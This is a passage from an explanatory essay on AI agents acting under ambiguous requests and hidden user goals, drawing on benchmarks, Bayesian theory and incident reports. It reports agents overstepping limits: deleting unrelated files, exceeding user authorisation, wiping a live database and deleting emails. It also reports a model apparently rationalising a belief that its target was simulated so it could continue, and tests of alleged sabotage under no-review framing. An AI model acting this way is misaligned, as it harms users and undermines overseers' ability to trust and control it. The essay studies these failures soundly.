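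A better test of judgement is whether agents respect limits that most people would take for granted. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured actions such as deleting unrelated files or rewriting settings that the user never mentioned. The coding agent Claude Code's rate of such actions was 0.0% when the prompt stated what the user had authorised and 17.1% when it didn't. Across the models they compared, removing that statement raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points. The tasks differ from AM-Bench's, but the rate is much lower than AM-Bench's, which is consistent with the view that many of AM-Bench's violations came from the wording of its requests.

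### Wrong targets in server administration

Ji and colleagues found that agents often guess on the software maintenance tasks in UnderSpecBench. The benchmark varies three things separately: how clearly a request states the action, how clearly it identifies the object, and whether the work is on a contained system or a shared one where mistakes spread and can't be undone. Each task has 32 wordings, for a total of 2,208 prompts.

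Vagueness about the object did the most damage. The table shows results for runs in which the agent acted, averaged over five agent-model pairs.

| Description of the object | Correct and nothing more | Wrong object | Exceeded the necessary scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names one object exactly | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Fits several objects | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |

The agents held back a little, acting in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest description compared with 70.9% with the clearest. Counting runs in which they took no action, the agents crossed a boundary in 27.0% to 46.3% of runs, depending on the pairing.

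The agents acted almost as often on shared systems, where a mistake could spread, as on contained ones (64.0% of the time versus 65.5%). An agent that always follows the most likely reading would behave this way. Suppose the reports agent puts the probability that it was meant to delete at 0.9. If a mistaken deletion scores −50, deleting has an average score of 4 and archiving 4.6, so an agent that chooses the higher average archives. If a mistaken deletion scores only −1, the average for deleting rises to 8.9, so it deletes. An agent that follows the most likely reading deletes in both cases.

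The agents asked more often as the object became vaguer, but hardly more often as the stakes rose. This may be because a vague object gives the agent an obvious question to ask ("which branch?"), while high stakes signal danger without pointing to a missing fact. The result is limited evidence of how agents decide, because the prompts conveyed the stakes only through their wording, at just two levels, and the models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

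How often agents exceeded the necessary scope also depended on the kind of system. They did so in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs when the task was to change a single item, such as a branch or a cached file. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and network traffic, and 77.2% for shared infrastructure, where one setting can affect many services.

### Exceeding the user's authority

An agent can know exactly what its user wants and still take actions the user hasn't allowed. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), using 286 tasks derived from 44 documented cases. For each task, they specified the request, what would count as finishing it, and the actions outside the agent's authority. In one case, a user asks for help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult a forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive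 code, then reports the correct fix.

Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, completed 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and harness to 26.6% for the worst. The tasks came from situations in which agents had already overstepped, so users should not expect the same rate in everyday work. But the score misses any forbidden actions that the researchers had not listed.

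Overall, agents took forbidden actions about as often at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). Even among runs that completed the task, 19.1% included a forbidden action. The stakes again had little influence. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action would cause direct harm, agents took it 17.9% of the time when it would and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

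Unlike in AM-Bench, a simulated user answered questions, but agents consulted it before finishing in only 31.8% of runs. They exceeded their authority in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the others. The difference held after adjusting for model, harness, effort and subject area. Zhang and colleagues describe it as an association, and it may still overstate the benefit of asking, since some tasks may both prompt a question and make overstepping less likely.

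### Real use and real accidents

Most actions that agents take in ordinary use are easier to undo than the ones in these tests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions that customers' agents took through the company's programming interface. About 0.8% of them, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of all the actions. Claude classified the actions, and some may have been simulations. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of 50-action runs would include at least one.

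In Claude Code, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. When users interrupted the agent, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. New users let the agent work without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with experience of 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, so they were still monitoring the agent's work.

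In 2026, an agent at the company PocketOS was reportedly working on a test system when it deleted the live database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental firms that relied on them. Ji and colleagues attribute the deletion to an instruction that didn't confine the agent to the test system. Without the backups, the company couldn't reverse the mistake in the usual way.

In another case, the user had stated the limit. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a blog post, describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the software apparently lost that instruction when it condensed the session record to fit the model's context, and the agent began deleting emails. She couldn't stop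 it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

Yue's request was unambiguous, so neither a better rule for choosing between interpretations nor a clarifying question would have helped. A limit in the prompt works only while it remains in the model's context. Denying the agent permission to delete would have worked regardless of what was in the context.

### What developers tell their agents to do

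Developers' published guidance combines several of these approaches. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, tells them to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). It also recommends controlling side effects to reduce the impact of mistakes in execution. Models should act within a "chain of command". *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that this means following the Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

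The decision rules require roughly that an agent consider which actions depend on an assumption. The agent can list the reports at once because doing so depends on no assumption about deletion or archiving, but deleting them depends entirely on one. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves the model to judge when a question is worth the interruption. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when tasks are ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same.

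Microsoft warns users that its agent Scout might misinterpret ambiguous or overly broad instructions and take actions they didn't intend. According to Microsoft's *Application card* for another product, Copilot Cowork, the agent pauses before a sensitive action, such as sending an email, and shows a dialog where the user can approve or cancel the action.

An approval dialog protects a user only if she reads it. Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic figures that Ji and colleagues cite, though many of those actions may well have deserved approval. If she is asleep, the dialog goes unanswered and the reports stay where they are. In the example, that outcome is worth 0, compared with 6.4 for an agent allowed to archive without asking.

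## When the right task is not among the possibilities considered

Approval dialogs, clarifying questions and rules for choosing between interpretations all start from a list of tasks the user might have in mind. For the old reports, that list has had two entries, deleting them and archiving them. Suppose the user made her request because her computer keeps warning that the disk is almost full, and the cause is a log file in another folder that grows by 2 gigabytes a day. The agent asks "Delete or archive?", she answers "delete", and the agent frees 10 gigabytes. The log file fills that space in five days and the warning returns, so she has lost the reports without fixing the problem.

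Nothing in the agent's belief pointed to the problem. Her answer cut the belief's entropy from 0.97 bits to zero, as the answer to a good question should. More evidence would not have helped either.

Bayes' rule updates a task's probability by multiplying it, so a task that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes. By contrast, three observations that are each ten times more likely under a task than under the alternatives raise its probability from 0.001 to about 0.5. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid such zeros Cromwell's rule, but an agent can't follow it for a task missing from its list of possible tasks.

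No method that keeps a belief over goals can infer a goal outside the set it considers. The CUP planner always had the right item among its 300 candidates. The robot in inverse reward design could avoid lava because its features included lava, and Carey's counterexamples to assistance games work by leaving the true reward out of the candidates.

A clarifying question can even do harm. Suppose one in ten users who send this request has the hidden disk problem, and the others want deletion or archiving in the usual proportions. For a user with the disk problem, archiving is worth 0, because the reports survive but the warning returns. Deletion is worth −50, because she gave up the reports without fixing the problem.

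| What the agent does | Average score it expects | Average score users get |
|---|---|---|
| Archives without asking | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Asks "Delete or archive?" and obeys | 10 | 4.0 |

The users with the hidden disk problem all answer "delete", and the agent treats that answer as correct. Under these payoffs, asking the question lowers the average score if more than about 7% of users have this problem.

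### The least bad hypothesis

One might hope that an agent with the wrong list would at least stay unsure. Usually it doesn't. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Berk with the first study, in 1966, of what Bayesian updating does when no hypothesis is right. If the observations are independent and one hypothesis is closest to the truth, the belief concentrates on

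$$\theta_0 = \arg\min_\theta \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

where p* is the true distribution of the observations and p_θ is the distribution that hypothesis θ predicts. The agent becomes certain of whichever hypothesis predicts least badly. Kleijn and van der Vaart make the same point for much richer models in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006): however far the truth lies from the model, all the probability stays inside it.

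Suppose the reports agent watches the user go through 100 old files. A user who wants old files gone would delete 90% of them, and one who wants an archive would delete 20%. This user is making room on her disk, so she deletes only the large files, which are 60 of the 100. If the agent starts with odds of 1.5 to 1 that she wants old files gone, it ends up 99.9% sure of it, even though 60 deletions is ten standard deviations from the number expected under either hypothesis.

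"Least bad" also refers only to prediction. The formula doesn't include payoffs, so the least bad hypothesis may be the one that leads to the most harmful action.

An agent may become sure of one of two equally wrong hypotheses, as Grünwald and van Ommen explain in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014). For example, an agent might consider only two possibilities for a fair coin, 80% heads or 80% tails. After 54 heads and 46 tails, an unremarkable result, the odds are 4⁸, or about 65,000 to 1, in favour of 80% heads. After 46 heads and 54 tails, the agent would be just as sure of 80% tails. The paper also cites a result on classification with an infinite-dimensional model, where the agent's belief stays on bad hypotheses forever but keeps shifting from one to another.

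### Small worlds and grand worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory its standard foundation, discussed this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). What he called a grand world would describe everything that could matter to a person's decisions. Nobody can reason about that, so people analyse a small world, in which each state combines many states of the grand world. Savage thought it ridiculous to demand that someone plan their whole life before making any choice. He admitted he had no general rule for picking a small world and thought the choice was a matter of judgement and experience.

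In the reports example, the small world has two states. One of them, "She wants deletion", covers both a user who worries about confidential data and a user who needs disk space. Treating these users as one state is harmless if deleting the reports solves the problem for both. It is no longer harmless if something else is filling the disk, because the best action then differs between the two users.

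A developer could respond by listing more states. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that any list fixed in advance will eventually fail, because AI systems change the world in which their goals have to apply. In his example, a developer defines consent as explicit approval, and then the assistant becomes so trusted that users approve things they would otherwise have refused. When the developer wrote the definition, nobody was asking whether such approval would still count as consent.

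Spizzirri's argument is philosophical, and he doesn't claim to prove that no fixed specification could work. He accepts that a closed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor. An agent that tidies folders is much closer to such a tool than to the autonomous systems he worries about, and the possibility it failed to consider is an ordinary one that a good office worker might well have thought of.

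### What behaviour can reveal about preferences

Even an agent with a complete list of possible goals has to know how people with each goal behave. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns her wishes into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

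They give the observer perfect knowledge of π, which is more than any amount of data could provide, and show that R could still be anything. Suppose the user archives every report. At least three explanations fit:

- She wants to archive them, and she does what she wants.
- She wants the opposite, and she always picks the worst action available.
- She has no preferences at all, and archiving is just what she does.

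Asking her doesn't escape the problem, because what she says is behaviour too. In terms of probability, the observer needs

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

and watching her does not supply P(p), the prior probability of each way of planning.

Scientists usually handle such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Each of the three explanations above takes little more code than a description of the behaviour, so all three are close to the shortest possible. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a realistic explanation also produces another explanation of about the same length that predicts identical behaviour.

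They also argue that a realistic account of a person is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is a conjecture with qualitative support. The formal results also depend on describing everything in a "reasonable" programming language, and the definition of "reasonable" includes a constant that someone has to choose.

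Solving this problem requires normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. A language model has been trained on many such judgements and has probably absorbed many of the assumptions behind them, so it is unlikely to conclude that the user wants the opposite of everything she does. Milder cases are still ambiguous. If she archives reports and never looks at them again, she may be careful or putting off a decision.

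In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study what an observer can learn about a person's reward function when the observer's assumption about how she plans is correct. Two reward functions are indistinguishable if they would produce the same data. This ambiguity matters only if the two would lead the agent to act differently. The table shows what stays undetermined even with unlimited data.

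| Data | Rewards that the data cannot tell apart |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour, showing every optimal action | All rewards with the same optimal actions |
| Noisy behaviour that favours better actions | Rewards that differ by potential shaping, or in how an action's average reward is divided among its possible results |
| Noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour | Rewards that differ only for transitions that cannot happen |
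| Error-free comparisons of the same stretches | Those, and at least rewards that differ in scale |

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. In effect, the agent receives a bonus for entering a state and loses it on leaving, so the shaping never changes which policy is best.

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. Suppose one user prefers archiving to deleting by 1 point and another by 5. If neither makes mistakes, both always choose archiving and look identical. Under the standard noise model with β = 1, they choose it 73% and 99% of the time, so their error rates reveal how strong their preferences are. An agent needs that information when it is unsure, because whether it should delete depends on how bad a mistaken deletion would be. But Skalse and colleagues point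 out that the extra information comes from the exact form of the noise, and real people's mistakes may not have that form.

For most kinds of data, the remaining ambiguity does no harm if the agent works in the environment where it learned, but this guarantee may not hold elsewhere. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of data, the learned reward may take any value wherever actions have different effects in the new environment. Suppose "delete" on the user's laptop always moves a file to a bin from which she can restore it. Nothing she does there can show how much she would mind losing a file permanently. If the agent then moves to a server where "delete" is final, the data don't limit the value it assigns to that loss. The theorem assumes the reward can depend on an action's result as well as the action itself, which seems right for deletion.

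### How errors in the assumptions spread

Every assumption that makes preferences identifiable can be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors the standard models of behaviour tolerate. Some are harmless, but even a mild error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

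Suppose the user is only just willing to spend 1 point of effort on archiving a report that she will need in a year. If the agent assumes that she discounts the future by 1% a week, it infers that the report will be worth 1/0.99⁵², or 1.7 points, when she needs it. If it assumes 5% a week, it infers a value of 14.4 points, more than eight times as much. Both figures are probably wrong, because behavioural research suggests that people don't discount at a constant rate.

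The agent may also be wrong about what the user could have done. If the archive was full on the day the agent watched her, and the agent did not know this, it would see her delete reports and conclude that she prefers deletion. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that such mistakes can be catastrophic.

An empirical study by Chan and colleagues (2021) found large errors in the inferred reward when the model of behaviour was wrong, and smaller errors as the model became more accurate. An agent that learns the model of behaviour and the reward together from the same data faces the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

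### Requests that rest on a misconception

Programmers call the user's situation an XY problem. She wants X (no more warnings), assumes that Y (clearing out the reports) will achieve it, and asks only for Y. *XYBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2026, tests whether language models notice such problems. In one example, a baker asks how to thicken frosting that keeps sliding off cupcakes, but the cupcakes are still too warm to frost.

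The benchmark has 8,115 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 6,272 of them from WikiHow guides, and most of the rest come from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The researchers removed questions for which a literal answer would have been enough. Five models each gave one answer per question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the answers. The table shows results for the Stack Overflow questions.

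| Share of answers | Five models | Top human answer |
|---|---|---|
| Includes a solution to the underlying problem | 59–71% | 67% |
| Focuses mainly on the underlying problem | 35–41% | 55% |

In most cases, then, the models did consider the right task, but they mentioned it only briefly and spent most of the answer on the request as worded. A similar agent would delete the reports and then mention that a log file looked large. A brief mention may be enough for a reader choosing among suggestions, but it comes too late if an agent has already acted.

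The comparison somewhat favors the people, because the researchers used the highest-scored human answers to establish what the underlying problem was. The judge agreed with human reviewers on an answer's main focus only 74% to 80% of the time. Every question in the set rests on a misconception, so the results don't show how often a model that looked harder for hidden problems would second-guess a sensible request. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer the newest.

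### Misjudged situations

An agent can also be wrong about what environment it is in. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models reached real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions said the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this false.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic later showed each piece of output from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be real. During the run, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72% and didn't address the question in the remaining 27%.

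So the model could recognise the evidence, and it did not give the right hypothesis a probability of zero. When investigators resumed the run at one point and asked how likely it was that the target was real, the model said 5%. When they asked why it was carrying on, it lowered the figure to 1–2%, although it had learned nothing new. The problem was how it weighed the evidence. Suppose a model starts at 1% for "real" and sees five signs that are each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Its probability should rise to 71%. But if it assumes that an elaborate simulation would be just as likely to contain each sign, the probability stays at 1%, and the model is almost as unlikely to change its mind as if it had never considered that the target might be real.

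Anthropic doubts that this was purely an honest mistake. When investigators added stronger signs that the system was real, the model acknowledged that possibility far more often but mostly continued as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real made it largely stop. Its stated belief may therefore have served partly to justify what it was already doing. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. The instructions did not specify which systems were in scope, and the model almost never questioned its assumption.

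An agent's beliefs about its situation can influence its work even when the task stays the same. Xinya Du tested this in *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026), after posts on social media accused Claude of sabotaging machine-learning research. Du gave Claude Code identical programming tasks with different descriptions of what would happen to its work. The main task was to write faster code for a graphics processor, and a smaller one was to fix a bug planted in a training script.

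*Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) covers 855 sessions in its updated study. Some prompts contained only the task. Others added that the code would become training data for a new model, and some of these also said either that no human would review it or that a senior engineer would check every line. With a limit of 60 minutes, about nine in ten of the faster programs passed with every version of the prompt. But when the prompt said the code would be training data and nobody would review it, sessions lasted 25% longer and used 22% more turns than with the plain task. Claude Code fixed the planted bug in all 162 sessions of the smaller task.

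In an earlier run with a 20-minute limit, the pass rate was 25% lower under the no-review description. The gap was smaller and inconclusive in the larger rerun, and the short limit had affected some descriptions more than others. The results therefore give little support to the accusation of sabotage. Du suggests that the agent may spend the extra time checking its work, which would be sensible if nobody else is going to, but doesn't commit to an explanation. Counts of minutes and turns can't show which explanation is right, because a careful agent and a stalling one could both produce them. People trying to infer an agent's aims from its behaviour thus face the same problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe for agents trying to infer people's aims.

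### Detecting a missing task

The simplest remedy is to check whether any of the hypotheses being considered fits the evidence. Andreea Bobu and colleagues developed such a check for robots that learn from human demonstrations and physical corrections. The robot assumes that a person with goal θ chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(β Q_θ(a)), where Q_θ(a) is how good the action is for that goal. It estimates β along with the goal. If some goal explains the person's actions well, the estimate of β is high and the robot learns from them. If no goal does, the estimate falls towards zero because the actions look random under every goal considered, and the robot's belief about the goal hardly changes.

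A check of this kind would flag the case of the user who deleted 60 of 100 files, since her behaviour was ten standard deviations from both predictions. But a poor fit doesn't show whether the person's goal is missing from those considered or the person is careless. The check also can't detect a missing goal that produces the expected behaviour. When the user with the disk warning answers "delete", the hypothesis that she wants deletion predicts her answer perfectly, even if her actual goal is something else.

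The agent could instead reserve some probability for "none of these". Suppose it gives this option 1% at the start and assumes that, if the option is true, the user would delete any given file with probability 0.5. After 15 files, of which she deletes 9, the probability of "none of these" rises to 52%. The agent therefore gets a useful warning long before it would have become certain of the wrong reading. The result depends on what the agent assumes "none of these" predicts, and there is no natural choice. The option also doesn't specify how good each action would be, so it can give the agent a reason to stop and find out more but can't help it choose what to do instead.

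Reserving probability for "none of these" does not fix the original question. If both answers are equally likely when "none of these" is true, hearing "delete" lowers the reserved probability from 1% to 0.8%. Adding "or something else?" to the question may not help either, because the user believes that deleting the reports will solve her problem.

An open question such as "What made you want to clean these up?" is more promising. She would probably mention the warning, and the agent could then list the largest files on the disk and find the log. Her reply would put a new task on the list, which Bayes' rule can't do. With the payoffs used earlier, and one user in ten having the disk problem, the average score is 10 if all of those users mention the warning and 7 if half of them do. Both are better than the 5.8 for archiving without asking.

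Open questions work only if the user knows her own purpose and states it. The manager who wanted someone to "look into the Henderson account" could not have answered one. Open questions also take more effort to answer than a choice between two options, and some current tests give agents no credit for asking them. Ask2Decide's operator and the simulated user that helped train Deng and colleagues' clarifier both rewarded only specific questions. An agent trained that way would learn to ask "Delete or archive?" rather than ask why the user wants the reports gone.
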